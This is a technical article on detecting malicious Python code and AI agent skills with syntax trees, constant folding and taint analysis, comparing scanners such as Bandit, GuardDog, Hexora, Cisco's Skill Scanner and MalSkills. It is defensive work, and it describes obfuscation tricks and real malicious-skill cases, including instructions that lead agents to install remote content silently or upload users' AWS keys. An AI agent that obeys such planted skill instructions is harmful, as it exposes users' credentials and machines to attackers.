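Real malware uses the form in the second input. The package xolokvhcqvifyf imported `base64` as `b` and ran a decoded string, all on one line of its `__init__.py`. Datadog's *Finding malicious PyPI packages through static code analysis* (2022) reports it as one of the first finds of GuardDog, its open source scanner. A text rule for `base64.b64decode` would not have matched that line, though a rule for `b64decode` alone would have. But programs can also rename the function with `from base64 import b64decode as d`, so that the call uses only the name `d`. `visit_ImportFrom` covers this case by storing `base64.b64decode` under `d`.

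The checker also handles the program that loads an icon with `b64decode` and runs a template with `exec` in an unrelated function. It rates the `exec` call medium rather than high because the call's arguments contain no decoder. But the three-line version of the chain also gets a medium rating, because it stores the decoded text in a variable and passes `exec` only a `Name` node. The checker would need data-flow analysis to connect the assignment to the `exec` call.

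### Layout, comments and nesting

Since the tree leaves out layout, a checker also finds code that an attacker has hidden from human readers with blank space. In 2023, attackers copied GitHub repositories of cryptocurrency and Discord tools and added malicious code to the copies. In the repository that Trend Micro examined, 521 spaces pushed the malicious code far beyond the right edge of the screen. The code used `exec` to fetch and run its next stage. A parser treats those spaces as a single gap between tokens, and the call to `exec` appears in the tree as an ordinary node. The node's column number, above 500, is also a small warning sign.

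Unusual letters can also hide a call from a simple text search. Unicode has several versions of the Latin letters, including a script style for mathematics, and Python converts them to plain letters when they occur in names. A call to `exec` in script letters therefore works normally. It appears in the tree as a call to plain `exec`, but a regular expression finds it only if the scanner first converts the text, as *Tracking malicious code execution in Python* (2025) points out. Letters from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic `е`, can look the same as Latin letters without being equivalent. Python treats a name with such a letter as a different name, and it appears that way in the tree.

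Nesting matters because each call in a chain is common in harmless code. In early 2026, Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, compared the declared and actual behaviour of 49,943 skills in OpenClaw's registry. It grouped the mismatches and found four multi-step threat categories, including a chain of encodings that leads to a dynamic `eval`. Unit 42 concluded that the threat comes from the combination of steps rather than any single step.

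The checker searches the arguments with `ast.walk`, which finds calls at any depth, so it correctly gives `exec(compile(base64.b64decode(data), "<string>", "exec"))` a high rating. But it gives the same rating to `exec(render(template, base64.b64decode(icon)))`, where the decoded icon may only be an image that the template inserts into a page. A stricter checker would list the functions that pass code through unchanged, such as `compile`, and search only inside calls to those.

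### Constant folding

Programs can build a string from pieces. Here is the harmless payload again, cut in two:

```python
exec(base64.b64decode("cHJpbnQo" + "ImhpIik="))
```

A signature for the complete encoded string doesn't match this line. In the tree, the argument of `b64decode` is now a `BinOp`, a node for an operation with two operands, and each half is a `Constant` below it. Because both halves are in the tree, a checker can join them by constant folding, which means computing the value of an expression made up only of constants. CPython's compiler also folds constants to speed programs up, but only after parsing, so the tree from `ast.parse` normally still has the separate halves.

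The checker folds an expression from the inside out. A constant folds to its own value. An addition folds if both operands do, and other operations follow similar rules. If any part depends on something unknown, such as a file or the current time, the checker leaves the whole expression unfolded. It carries out a short list of recognised operations in its own code and never passes the expression to `eval`. It should also limit the size of results, because an expression as short as `"a" * 10**10` describes a string of ten billion letters.

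The same method recovers function names. The built-in function `getattr` looks up an attribute by a name given as a string, so `getattr(builtins, "pr" + "int")("hi")` indirectly calls `print`. Once the checker has folded the string, it can resolve the call to `builtins.print`.

Hexora, an open source scanner for malicious Python, folds strings in this way. According to *Tracking malicious code execution in Python*, written by Hexora's developer, the scanner evaluates basic string operations such as joining and reversing, and raises an alarm only if the result is a call to `exec` or `eval`. The alarm then has a very high confidence level, because programmers rarely have an innocent reason to assemble the word `exec` from fragments. Attackers who put more effort into hiding a call therefore make it stand out more once a scanner has resolved it.

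### Decoding the payload and scanning it again

A base64 string that the checker can fold is a string it can also decode. The decoded text is usually Python, so the checker can parse it into a second tree and look for chains there. The small checker needs one new method and a few lines in `visit_Call`:

```python
    def fold(self, node):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Constant):
            return node.value
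        if isinstance(node, ast.BinOp) and isinstance(node.op, ast.Add):
            left, right = self.fold(node.left), self.fold(node.right)
            if isinstance(left, str) and isinstance(right, str):
                return left + right
        if isinstance(node, ast.Call) and node.args:
            if self.full_name(node.func) == "base64.b64decode":
                text = self.fold(node.args[0])
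                if isinstance(text, (str, bytes)):
                    return base64.b64decode(text)
        return None

    # in visit_Call, after storing the finding:
            code = self.fold(node.args[0]) if node.args else None
            if isinstance(code, (str, bytes)) and self.depth > 0:
                inner = ChainFinder(self.depth - 1)
                inner.aliases = dict(self.aliases)
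                inner.visit(ast.parse(code))
                self.findings += inner.findings
```

The file must also import `base64`, and `__init__` must accept and store a `depth`, for example 3. The inner finder gets a copy of the aliases because code run by `exec` can normally use names from the surrounding program, including imported modules.

To see the repetition at work, take the one-line chain from the start of this section and encode all 42 characters of it:

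```python
import base64
exec(base64.b64decode("ZXhlYyhiYXNlNjQuYjY0ZGVjb2RlKCJjSEpwYm5Rb0ltaHBJaWs9Iikp"))
```

| Remaining depth | Code in the tree | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The file itself | `exec` on decoded data, high |
| 2 | `exec(base64.b64decode("cHJpbnQoImhpIik="))` | `exec` on decoded data, high |
| 1 | `print("hi")` | None |

The checker only converts text and builds trees, so it never runs the payload. The last row, unlike the first two, also gives an analyst the readable payload, which is harmless in this case. With raw-tool, the process would have stopped after the first layer because the package didn't contain the second.

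The depth limit keeps an attacker from tying up the scanner with thousands of layers. A scanner that reaches the limit should report it. Skill Scanner, Cisco's open source tool for agent skills, does this for nested archives. By default it accepts three levels and reports anything deeper as a high-severity finding, according to Cisco's *Features*. It also rejects archives that expand to more than 100 times their compressed size. A checker that decompresses payloads with `zlib` needs a similar limit on expansion.

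Only some decoders are safe for a checker to run. `b64decode` and `zlib.decompress` turn bytes into other bytes. But `pickle`, Python's format for storing objects, can call functions while it loads, so a checker that unpickles a payload may run the attack. After several rounds of obfuscation, the code in xolokvhcqvifyf ended with `marshal.loads`, which loads Python's internal format for compiled code. Python's documentation also warns against using `marshal` to load untrusted data. When a checker reaches a `pickle` or `marshal` load, it should report the call without loading the data.

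A finished tool also has to catch errors from `b64decode`, which fails on malformed base64, and from `ast.parse`, which fails on decoded data that isn't Python. A parsing failure can help distinguish code from other data, such as an embedded image, which will almost never be valid Python. Successful parsing is weaker evidence of code when the string is short, since the decoded word `hello` is a valid Python program consisting of one name.

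Scanners for other purposes use the same approach. CredSweeper, which searches for passwords and keys that developers have left in files, decodes text that looks like base64 and scans the result recursively. The text must be at least 12 symbols long, the encoded size of eight bytes. A checker can undo only the encodings that its developers have built in. *Multiple BaseXX Obfuscations* (Mertens, 2021) states that most security tools can decode base64 on the fly. It describes a malicious Python script that used several encodings of this kind and that only 2 of 58 antivirus engines had flagged.

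### Bandit and Bandit4Mal

Developers run Bandit on their own programs to find security weaknesses. It is published by PyCQA, a group that maintains tools for checking Python code. Bandit parses each file into a syntax tree and applies small tests to the tree's nodes. Test B102 reports every use of `exec`, with medium severity and high confidence. Bandit's *B102* classifies the problem as CWE-78, the entry for operating system command injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. A separate test, B307, covers `eval` and belongs to a group of tests for blacklisted calls.

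Bandit's B102 check flags `exec` without looking at its argument. Bandit's documentation shows the result for `exec("do evil")`, where the argument is a readable string, and Calmcode's *bandit* tutorial shows it for `exec(cmd)`, where the argument is a variable. Both results have the same severity and confidence. A decode-and-execute chain would therefore look no worse in Bandit's output than the `exec` in a template engine. This is reasonable for Bandit's purpose, because developers who review their own code don't suspect that anything is hidden in it. They want to know about each `exec` because an outsider might be able to influence its input.

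Bandit4Mal is a fork of Bandit built to find malware. Like Bandit, it runs tests on the nodes of a syntax tree, but its tests check for code patterns common in malicious packages.

### GuardDog before and after 2026

GuardDog began in 2022 with rules for Semgrep, a static analysis tool whose rules look like the code they search for. An early GuardDog rule used the pattern `requests.$METHOD(...)`, in which `$METHOD` matches any function name in the `requests` library and the three dots match any arguments. Semgrep parses both the pattern and the program and compares their structure, so a rule's author doesn't have to write a syntax-tree visitor. The pattern `exec(base64.b64decode(...))` would be enough to find the nested chain. GuardDog's `exec-base64` rule used Semgrep's taint analysis to also find base64 data that reached `exec` or `eval` through intermediate steps.

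In June 2026, Datadog replaced Semgrep with YARA, a text-matching program. Datadog's *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026) gives several reasons. Semgrep used a lot of memory on large files and was slow on packages with many files, partly because each scan started a new process. The rules also fitted the examples Datadog had developed them from so closely that they tended to miss new malware.

GuardDog's source rules are thus text rules again, and they can't identify which call contains which. To compensate, GuardDog combines matches. Some rules identify capabilities, such as opening network connections, and others identify threat indicators, such as a suspicious domain name or a deobfuscation routine. A capability and a threat indicator together count as a risk, with a lower severity if they are in different files. Datadog's *GuardDog* explains that a capability alone isn't malicious, since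 a network library is supposed to make network requests, and that an indicator alone may come from documentation or test data.

This test is looser than nesting. The program with the icon and the template might still produce a risk, because both of its calls are in one file. The design gains speed and can handle some code that no rule's author foresaw. By default, however, GuardDog's YARA scan skips files ending in `.md`, which limits its use for agent skills, because many keep their commands in SKILL.md.

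### Hexora

Hexora works entirely on the syntax tree and uses the parser from ruff, a fast Python style checker. PyPI's *hexora* page lists 40 rules. HX3000 covers possible code execution, and HX4010 covers the execution of code that may be obfuscated. HX6000 reports long base64 strings whether or not anything runs them. A payload in a nested chain can therefore produce two findings, one for the call and one for the string.

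The confidence level Hexora assigns to a finding depends on how the program makes the call. In the developer's example, a base64 string on its own gets medium confidence. Code execution can get medium, high or very high confidence, and Hexora raises the level when it detects an attempt at obfuscation. Even `globals()["__builtins__"].eval("print(123)")`, whose argument is harmless and readable, gets high confidence because it accesses `eval` in such an unusual way.

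Since version 0.3, Hexora has also scored each file with a machine-learning model, mainly to remove false positives. The model uses the structure of the code and the results of the rules. *Hexora v0.3* (2026) reports that, before the model was added, the developer's scans of new PyPI packages produced 5 to 10 false positives for each real finding, a precision of 9% to 17%. The remaining false positives come mostly from AI projects, which often use dynamic execution and store images or text as base64.

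### Cisco's Skill Scanner

Skill Scanner examines whole skills, including SKILL.md. Its static analyser is always on and makes 14 passes over a skill. Cisco's *Static Analyzer* describes three sources of rules: regular expressions, YARA rules and checks written in Python. Each regular-expression rule has a category, a severity and, optionally, a list of file types it applies to. It can also include exclusion patterns, which cancel a match in contexts that the rule's author knows to be harmless. The Python checks cover things such as the skill's header and its permitted tools. The analyser handles look-alike letters in a separate pass because text patterns don't convert them.

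The tool uses the syntax tree only if the user adds the option `--use-behavioral`. It then parses each Python file, lists its functions, imports, calls and strings, and marks functions that use the network, start other programs or call `eval` or `exec`. Cisco's *Behavioral Analyzer* emphasizes combinations. Reading an environment variable is a medium finding by itself but becomes critical if the code also makes a network request. Calling `eval` and starting another program is a separate critical finding. The analyser also tracks data between such calls and scans Python and shell snippets inside Markdown files.

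With its default settings, Skill Scanner therefore checks Python source by pattern matching, much as the current GuardDog does. Of the tools in this comparison, only Bandit, Bandit4Mal and Hexora check the syntax tree of every Python file by default.

### Severity levels instead of verdicts

None of these tools can treat `exec` on generated or decoded data as proof of an attack, because template engines and programs protected with PyArmor also run code that they produce or restore at run time. Jupyter similarly sends each cell the user types to a process that compiles and executes it, and saved notebooks store their charts as base64 images. Template engines and notebooks differ from malware in who wrote the code and why, which a syntax tree doesn't record. With PyArmor, the tree doesn't show the protected code either, because it is encrypted.

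Scanner developers therefore attach levels to their findings and leave the decision to the user. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) sorted 58,674 pattern rules for scanning skills into three levels. Low-rated patterns, such as a reference to a standard system folder, are common in harmless software. Medium-rated patterns, such as unusual data encoding, are dual-use. High-rated patterns, such as code that sends environment variables elsewhere, are rare in harmless software. They treat a match at any level as supporting evidence for a later stage of analysis.

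The levels mean different things in different tools:

| Tool | What it rates | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Each finding | Severity and confidence, each low, medium or high |
| Hexora | Each finding, and each file | Confidence from low to very high, plus a score for the file |
| Skill Scanner | Each finding | Safe, info, low, medium, high, critical |
| GuardDog | Each package | 0 to 10 |

High confidence in Bandit's B102 check means that the program almost certainly uses `exec`, while in Hexora it means that the code is probably malicious. Severity ratings also differ: Bandit gives `exec` a medium severity, but Cisco's documentation rates a plain `eval` as critical. The two functions carry much the same risk, so most of the difference in severity comes from how the tools assign ratings.

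The risk level for a given score can change even between versions of the same tool. GuardDog computes its score from four factors: the highest severity found (30%), how specific the matched patterns are to malware (30%), how complete the attack is (20%) and how sophisticated it is (20%). When version 3.0 came out in June 2026, a score of 7.3 counted as high risk and "likely malicious". The documentation for version 3.2, from August, puts the same score in the medium band, which now extends to 7.5.

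Users can also adjust the levels. Skill Scanner has three presets (strict, balanced and permissive), and a policy file can change a single rule's severity or turn it off. This lets a company that builds notebooks accept `exec` in its own skills and still have it flagged in skills from strangers. Skill Scanner can also block a build if any finding reaches a chosen severity, and Hexora can hide findings below a chosen confidence.

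With a threshold of high, the small checker above would reject a skill that contains the nested chain. It would accept the same skill if the author stored the decoded text in a variable on one line and passed that variable to `exec` on the next, because it rates that version below high.

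## Following a value from decoder to execution

The harmless program below separates the decoder from `exec` with variables, a loop and a helper function. The letters label the statements for the analysis that follows.

```python
import base64

def unpack(text):
    return base64.b64decode(text)

data = "Y0hKcGJuUW9JbWhwSWlrPQ=="    # A
for layer in range(2):               # B
    data = unpack(data)              # C
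code = data.decode()                 # D
exec(code)                           # E
```

The string is the doubly encoded payload from earlier. The loop decodes it twice, and `exec` then prints `hi`. The only call to `b64decode` is inside the definition of `unpack`, so a rule for nested calls doesn't match. The programmer may not have been hiding anything, since people often split code into variables and functions.

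Finding this chain requires data-flow analysis, the static tracking of which values can reach which points in a program. *About data flow analysis*, in the manual for GitHub's code analysis tool CodeQL, explains how the graph built for this analysis differs from a syntax tree. The graph's nodes are the parts of a program that carry values at run time, so an expression has a node but an `if` statement does not. An edge means that a value may flow from one node to the other.

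### Sources, sinks and sanitisers

Taint analysis is a form of data-flow analysis that marks some values as tainted and follows the mark. Taint starts at a source and causes a finding if it reaches a sink. On the way, propagators such as assignments and function calls pass it on, and sanitisers remove it. In Semgrep, the author of a rule describes sources, sinks and sanitisers as code patterns. The core of a rule for the decode-and-execute chain is short:

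```yaml
mode: taint
pattern-sources:
  - pattern: base64.b64decode(...)
pattern-sinks:
  - pattern: exec(...)
```

Plain data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same. After `y = x + 1`, it no longer connects `y` with `x`, whereas taint analysis marks `y` because its value derives from `x`. The example requires taint analysis because `data.decode()` in statement D creates a new string from the decoded bytes.

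Most taint rules look for weaknesses in legitimate programs, where the source is outside input such as a web request. CodeQL's *Analyzing data flow in Python* models decoding as a step that preserves taint. In malware, the payload may already be in the file, so a rule has to treat the decoder as the source. A rule can reasonably trust any function named `sanitize` in a company's own code, but in a stranger's skill that function may do nothing.

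### Solving the data-flow equation

For each statement, the analysis keeps two sets of variables. IN holds those that may be tainted just before the statement runs, and OUT those that may be tainted just after. The two are related by

OUT = GEN ∪ (IN − KILL)

where GEN is the set of variables that the statement taints and KILL the set that it overwrites. IN is the union of the OUT sets of all predecessors, the statements that can run immediately before this one.

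| Statement | Predecessors | GEN | KILL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | ∅ | {data} |
| B | A, C | ∅ | {layer} |
| C | B | {data} | {data} |
| D | B | {code} if `data` is in IN, otherwise ∅ | {code} |
| E | D | ∅ | ∅ |

B has two predecessors because the program reaches the top of the loop from A the first time and from C after each repetition. The loop ends at B, so D follows B and not C. C taints `data` whatever its IN set contains, because `unpack` returns decoded data.

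The sets for B and C depend on each other, so the analysis starts with every set empty and recomputes them in order until a whole round changes nothing. The table shows the OUT sets.

| Statement | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ |
| B | ∅ | ∅ | {data} | {data} |
| C | ∅ | {data} | {data} | {data} |
| D | ∅ | ∅ | {code, data} | {code, data} |
| E | ∅ | ∅ | {code, data} | {code, data} |

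In round 1, the analysis computes B before C has tainted anything, so D receives an empty set and the call to `exec` looks clean. A single pass from top to bottom would end here and miss the chain. In round 2, the taint from C travels back to the top of the loop and on to D, which passes it to `code`. Round 3 changes nothing, so the analysis has reached a fixed point and stops. The IN set of E now contains `code`, which is the argument of `exec`, so the analysis reports the chain.

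The process always ends because sets only gain variables from round to round, and five statements and three variables allow at most 15 additions.

KILL prevents some false alarms. If a line between D and E assigned the readable string `"print('hi')"` to `code`, KILL would remove `code` from the set of tainted variables. Only `data` would still be tainted at E, so the analysis would report nothing.

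### Functions and the call graph

The solution assumed that `unpack` returns decoded data. An analyser can infer this from the function's body and store it in a summary. Pysa, Meta's taint analyser for Python, does this for every function. According to Pysa's *Implementation Details*, a summary records which arguments reach a sink, which sources the function returns and which arguments pass their taint to the return value. The summary for `unpack` would record that it returns data from a source. A second function that only called `unpack` and returned the result would get the same entry one round later.

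An analyser needs a call graph, a record of each function's calls to other functions, to know which summaries depend on which. When a function's summary changes, Pysa re-analyses its callers, and it repeats this until no summary changes. This is another fixed point, computed over functions instead of statements. Pysa reports a flow in the function where the tainted value meets a path to the sink. That function may contain neither the decoder nor the `exec`.

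A Python call graph is partly guesswork, because the function that `tool.run()` calls depends on the type of `tool` at runtime. Pysa assumes that the call could reach any subclass's version of the method. Its documentation shows a warning about a method with 106 such versions, all of which would receive the taint. Pysa's *General Tips* also warns of the opposite error: Pysa may miss a flow when the scanned code doesn't include a definition.

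Packages raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a program's dependencies can contain far more code than the program itself. Duan, Alrawi and colleagues addressed it in *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) by analysing each dependency separately and summarising the functions it exports. For example, if a library function passes its argument to a network call, that function can be treated as a sink when analysing any program that uses the library.

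### Choosing between cost and accuracy

An analyser that looks at one function at a time would miss the example, because neither `unpack` nor the code that calls it contains a complete flow. Semgrep's free Community Edition works this way, so it has no access to a function's definition when it analyses a call to it. By default, it assumes that the call passes taint from its arguments to its result. But the argument of `unpack` is an ordinary string, which the rule above doesn't count as a source. Inside `unpack`, the decoded value is tainted, but the function returns it without running it.

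Choosing a different taint source would help. Pysa's *Advanced Topics* shows how to treat every string that matches a regular expression as a source. If a rule did this for long base64 strings, `data` would be tainted from statement A onwards, and even an analysis that examines one function at a time could follow it to `exec`. However, the rule would also follow every image and certificate embedded as base64.

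Analysing more code at once generally takes more time and memory. Semgrep's paid version can track taint across the functions of one file almost as fast as within a single function. It can also track taint across files, but only in some languages, and for this Semgrep specifies at least 4 GB of memory per processor core and recommends 8 GB or more. According to CodeQL's manual, tracking flow through a whole program is more powerful than tracking it within a function, but is less precise and takes much more time and memory.

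Analysers also differ in how closely they follow the order of events. The equation respects the order of statements, because each statement has its own sets. A cheaper method keeps one set for the whole function, and would raise an alarm about a variable that the program runs first and fills with a decoded icon afterwards. Even the equation ignores how one condition relates to another, which causes a false alarm here:

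```python
content = "print('hi')"
if has_icon:
    content = base64.b64decode(icon)
if not has_icon:
    exec(content)
```

No run of this program executes decoded data, because the two conditions exclude each other. But the second `if` can follow either outcome of the first, so the analysis takes the union of the two sets, which contains `content`. Semgrep's *Data flow overview* describes this as a deliberate trade-off, in which the tool considers every path, including those that no run can take. To rule out impossible paths, an analysis has to track each path separately, and 30 independent conditions in a row produce more than a billion paths.

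### Where the trail breaks

The sets in the equation contain variable names, but programs also keep values in lists, objects and files. Semgrep's *Advanced taint analysis techniques* gives the example of a program that adds a tainted value to a Python set and later takes an element out. Semgrep misses this flow by default because it doesn't model `add` as putting its argument into the set. A rule writer can specify this with an extra propagator. Semgrep also tracks taint by variable rather than by object in memory, so when two variables refer to the same list, a change made through one doesn't taint the other.

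Object attributes are easier to track as long as the program writes out their names. Semgrep can record that `x.a.b` is tainted while `x.a` is not. Tracking this much detail soon takes a lot of computation, especially in loops that nest dictionaries, which can create unlimited entries. Beyond a certain threshold, Pysa marks the whole object as tainted. A later use of a harmless entry then causes a false alarm, so Pysa labels the finding to help reviewers discard it.

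When a program writes data to a file and reads it back later, the two steps are linked by the file's path, which is usually not derived from the data. The malicious PyPI package colorsapi, which Datadog found in 2022, downloaded an image, saved it to disk, extracted hidden code from the saved file and passed that code to `exec`. One statement writes the downloaded data to the file, and a later statement opens the file by name. To connect them, an analyser has to recognise that both paths are the same and treat the file like a variable. GuardDog had a separate rule for code hidden in images.

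When an analyser loses track of a value, it can either assume that taint gets through or drop it. Most tools mix the two approaches. Semgrep and Pysa both assume by default that an unknown function passes taint from its arguments to its return value. But Pysa also assumes that functions don't modify their arguments, so it misses a value that a helper function appends to a list. Pysa has an option to turn this assumption off, but the analysis then takes much longer and raises more false alarms. Semgrep has an option to treat unknown functions as safe.

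Semgrep is not guaranteed to find every flow, and it does not track how code run by `eval` and similar functions changes the program's variables. No settings could eliminate both missed flows and false alarms, because determining exactly which values reach a sink is undecidable.

### Tracking across a whole skill

*SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives taint analysis the highest weight among its scanner's five stages because complete chains are rare in harmless code. But a chain in a skill can pass through several kinds of file.

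According to Cisco's *Architecture*, Skill Scanner runs taint analysis on shell pipelines by default. A pipeline such as `base64 -d | bash` is easy to follow because each command's output is the next command's input. For Python, the optional behavioural analyser solves the data-flow equation much as above, but its documented sources are function parameters, credential files and environment variables. Decoded data isn't on the list, so Skill Scanner would presumably flag the example program's `exec` call but not its link to the decoder.

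Cisco also describes a test skill in which one script collects passwords, a second encodes them and a third sends them out. The scanner detects it mainly because credential access and network calls occur in the same skill. It only partly follows values between files. Cisco's separate scanner for MCP servers goes further. It treats every tool parameter as untrusted and, according to Cisco, tracks the data across functions and modules.

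*MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the graph to files that aren't code. In its example, a malicious skill is disguised as a helper for remote-access problems. `SKILL.md` contains instructions for the agent to prepare a bundle of diagnostic files. `config.yaml` contains an upload address and a command that copies the user's Amazon access keys into the bundle, and `post.js` sends the bundle to that address. Each file could belong to a real support tool, so a scanner has to connect them to detect the theft.

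The first of MalSkills' three stages collects security-sensitive operations, such as reading a key or opening a connection. It uses 2,665 Semgrep rules for ten programming languages, and a language model adds operations that the rules miss, including those that SKILL.md describes in prose. The model must give line numbers and must not judge whether the skill is malicious.

The second stage builds a graph with four kinds of node: files, operations, the things operated on (such as a path or an address) and values. A conventional analyser traces values through Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. Where it loses the trail, the language model may fill the gap, for instance by inferring that a variable named `token`, the words "API key" in the instructions and a credentials field in a manifest all mean the same secret. Slightly simplified, the decisive part of the graph for the example is:

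```
config.yaml → read command → ~/.aws/credentials
                                  ↓ value flow
post.js     → axios.post   → contents of the upload
```

The graph doesn't record the full order of events, because the agent decides at run time which steps to take. In the third stage, MalSkills searches connected operations for known attack patterns, and the language model then assesses the relevant part of the graph.

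On 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills, MalSkills caught 92 of the malicious ones and raised 5 false alarms. The researchers then removed one component at a time:

| Version | Malicious skills caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 92 | 5 |
| Without rule-based extraction | 27 | 0 |
| Without the model's extraction | 91 | 5 |
| Without pattern matching on the graph | 92 | 5 |
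| Without the model's assessment | 82 | 49 |

The patterns alone flagged nearly half of the harmless skills. A command that downloads a script and runs it looks the same in the graph whether the script comes from a reputable company or an attacker. Every version included the graph, so the experiment doesn't measure how much tracking values across files contributes. The malicious skills also came from attacks that others had already discovered, and many of those attacks were fairly explicit.

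In a scan of 150,108 skills from seven registries, MalSkills flagged 620, and Wang and colleagues manually confirmed 400 as malicious, a precision of about 65%. They classified 359 of the 400 as data theft and only one as stealth or obfuscation, but each skill got a single label, and a skill that steals data may also hide its code. Many of the 220 false alarms were skills that install software from the internet or log in to remote services. To judge such a skill, a reviewer often has to examine the program it downloads, which isn't in the skill's folder and therefore isn't in the graph.

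## Where the syntax tree stops being informative

A syntax tree records the code in one Python file. But the harm can also lie in something the tree leaves out, such as the value of a variable, the content of a web page or the meaning of an English sentence. Real attacks and demonstrations show six such gaps.

### Names computed at run time

The tree identifies the function in a call only by the expression that the author wrote. Usually this is a plain name, but it can also be a calculation:

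```python
getattr(module, name)("hi")
```

The tree for this line has one call inside another:

```
Call
  func: Call
    func: Name 'getattr'
    args:
      Name 'module'
      Name 'name'
  args:
    Constant 'hi'
```

If `module` holds Python's `builtins` module and `name` holds the string `print`, the line prints `hi`. With other values it passes `hi` to some other function. The small checker built earlier replaces the computed function with a question mark, finds no match in its list and reports nothing.

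When both values are in the file, constant folding and data-flow analysis can often recover them. But if `name` comes from a settings file, a user's input or a server's reply, its value may not exist yet when the scan runs. It has also been proved that no static method can resolve such names in every program.

Wang and colleagues' PyFEX paper reproduces two pieces of malware whose disguised `exec` calls can still be found in the syntax tree. Pbot assigns `exec` to a variable with a meaningless name and calls that instead. A checker that records only import aliases misses the call, but one that also treats the assignment of a function as an alias finds it. The malicious PyPI package ultrarequest imports a module, apparently `builtins`, whose name it spells in numeric character codes, and calls the module's `exec`. A text search for the module's name fails, but the parser translates the codes,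 so the tree contains the name in ordinary letters. The call is in a class for HTTP errors, which normal use may rarely reach, but a tree visitor examines code whether or not it runs.

Finding the call doesn't reveal the payload. According to Wang and colleagues, a static detector can easily flag Pbot as suspicious, but Pbot's layers of encoding make it hard to tell what the program does.

A scanner's best option is to resolve what it can and report the remaining computed calls as unresolved, with their line numbers. These findings deserve moderate severity, because plug-in systems and test runners also look up functions by name. Knowing part of the function's name can help set the severity. For example, Python's `cmd` module, which programmers use to build text interfaces, joins `do_` to the command the user types and looks up a method of that name. The scanner can't determine which method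 will run, but it can limit the candidates to methods of one object that start with `do_`. A lookup in `builtins` or `os` with no known part of the name could reach far more dangerous functions.

### Code that arrives after the scan

On June 22, 2026, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo of the security firm AIR published the results of an experiment with a skill called `brand-landingpage`. The skill interviews users about their brand and then generates a web page with Google Stitch, a design tool. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) found no download command, hidden text or other malicious line in the skill's SKILL.md.

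The instructions tell the agent to consult the documentation for Stitch's programming library, treat it as authoritative and, if the library is missing, install it without bothering the user. Hoppe points out that an honest author could write the same instructions for a young product. The only thing wrong was an address at the end of the file. It contained the product's name but belonged to AIR, not Google. After the skill passed review, AIR changed the content behind the link.

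*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the skill got past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and that every scanner AIR tried rated it safe. AIR, which sells security products, promoted the skill with an Instagram ad and by its own count reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. The payload collected only the user's email address. The flaw in the scanning process doesn't depend on the number of agents reached. Hoppe could still inspect the file in a public repository three months later.

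A static analyser can read the address but not the content that the agent will receive from it. Fetching the page during the scan would not have helped, because the page was still harmless then.

Attackers can also change the skill itself. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs found on skills.sh. The attackers published clones of existing skills and later added code that steals credentials. One family of these clones reached 1.7 million downloads. The added code was in the skills' own files, so a second scan could have found it. Vercel and Microsoft removed the malicious skills, but users still have to delete the copies they installed.

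A link can become dangerous even if the skill's author does nothing, because programmers often put made-up web addresses in their examples and someone else may later register them. Ahmed (2026), in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams*, reports that Manifold Security found such addresses in 359,000 files on GitHub and in 349 agent skills. The sites sent some visitors to scams. They also showed different content to different visitors (cloaking), so a scanner that follows the link may get a harmless page.

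Static analysis can still list the external addresses in a skill and flag those from which the agent is told to install software or take instructions. Comparing each address with the official site of the product it names would have exposed `brand-landingpage`. For software downloads, a reviewer can also require an exact version and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file changes. The installer can then reject an altered file, and pip has an option to enforce this. Hashes don't suit a live documentation page, because legitimate documentation changes too. The skill's author can instead copy the necessary instructions into the skill's folder, where a scanner can read them, and the marketplace can scan each new version.

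### Code that is not Python source

A scanner for Python source normally opens files ending in `.py`. Skills and packages can also contain compiled Python, complete executables and shell commands.

The PyPI package fshec2 is an early example of malware in compiled Python. It had three files, and the two with readable source looked harmless. The third, `full.pyc`, contained only bytecode. One of the readable files loaded it through `importlib`, a library for importing modules programmatically, although an ordinary import statement would have worked. The compiled module collected the username, the machine's name and lists of files, and set the machine to fetch further commands on a schedule.

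The security company ReversingLabs reported fshec2 to PyPI on April 17, 2023, and PyPI removed it the same day. PyPI's security team said it hadn't seen this type of attack before. File names on the attacker's server suggested that at least two machines were infected. A syntax-tree check of the package would have produced two correct trees and, at most, flagged the unusual import.

ReversingLabs found the malicious code by decompiling the third file, which means reconstructing source code from its bytecode. The reconstructed source contained web addresses with bare IP numbers and code that starts other processes. But decompilers make mistakes, and Wang and colleagues report that attackers deliberately exploit decompiler bugs, as they did in Pbot's bytecode.

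A scanner can fall back on the bytecode, because the compiled file still lists the names and constants the code uses. The bytecode format changes between Python versions, so the scanner needs a separate reader for each one, and it must read the file as data without loading it as a module. A simpler rule is to report any `.pyc` file that has no matching source file. Some companies ship their products this way to keep the source private, but there is seldom a reason to do so with an open source package or a skill.

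PyInstaller, a legitimate tool, packs a Python program, its libraries and the interpreter into one executable. A standard scanner that opens this file finds PyInstaller's own start-up code. The program itself is compressed in the data section, as Wang and colleagues explain, and only a tool built for the format can unpack it. Unpacking produces bytecode, which presents the same problem for the scanner as fshec2.

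Other executables have no connection with Python. In a campaign that AIR named TrojanPony, an attacker has been publishing "improved" copies of popular coding skills since July 2026. Each copy includes the genuine, validly signed updater for the text editor Notepad++ and a malicious library, which the updater loads when it starts and which installs a password stealer. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that AIR counted 487 public repositories with these files on November 26, of which 413 were forks (copies made through GitHub). Both this article and Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* note that one copy was still on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

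The updater's signature is real, so checking it would not help. A scanner should identify every file by its content rather than its extension, report any executable or library, and pass it to a malware scanner built for such files. This rule would raise few false alarms in a skill marketplace, because most skills have no scripts, let alone Windows programs. A skill that gives advice on coding style has no obvious need for a Windows program.

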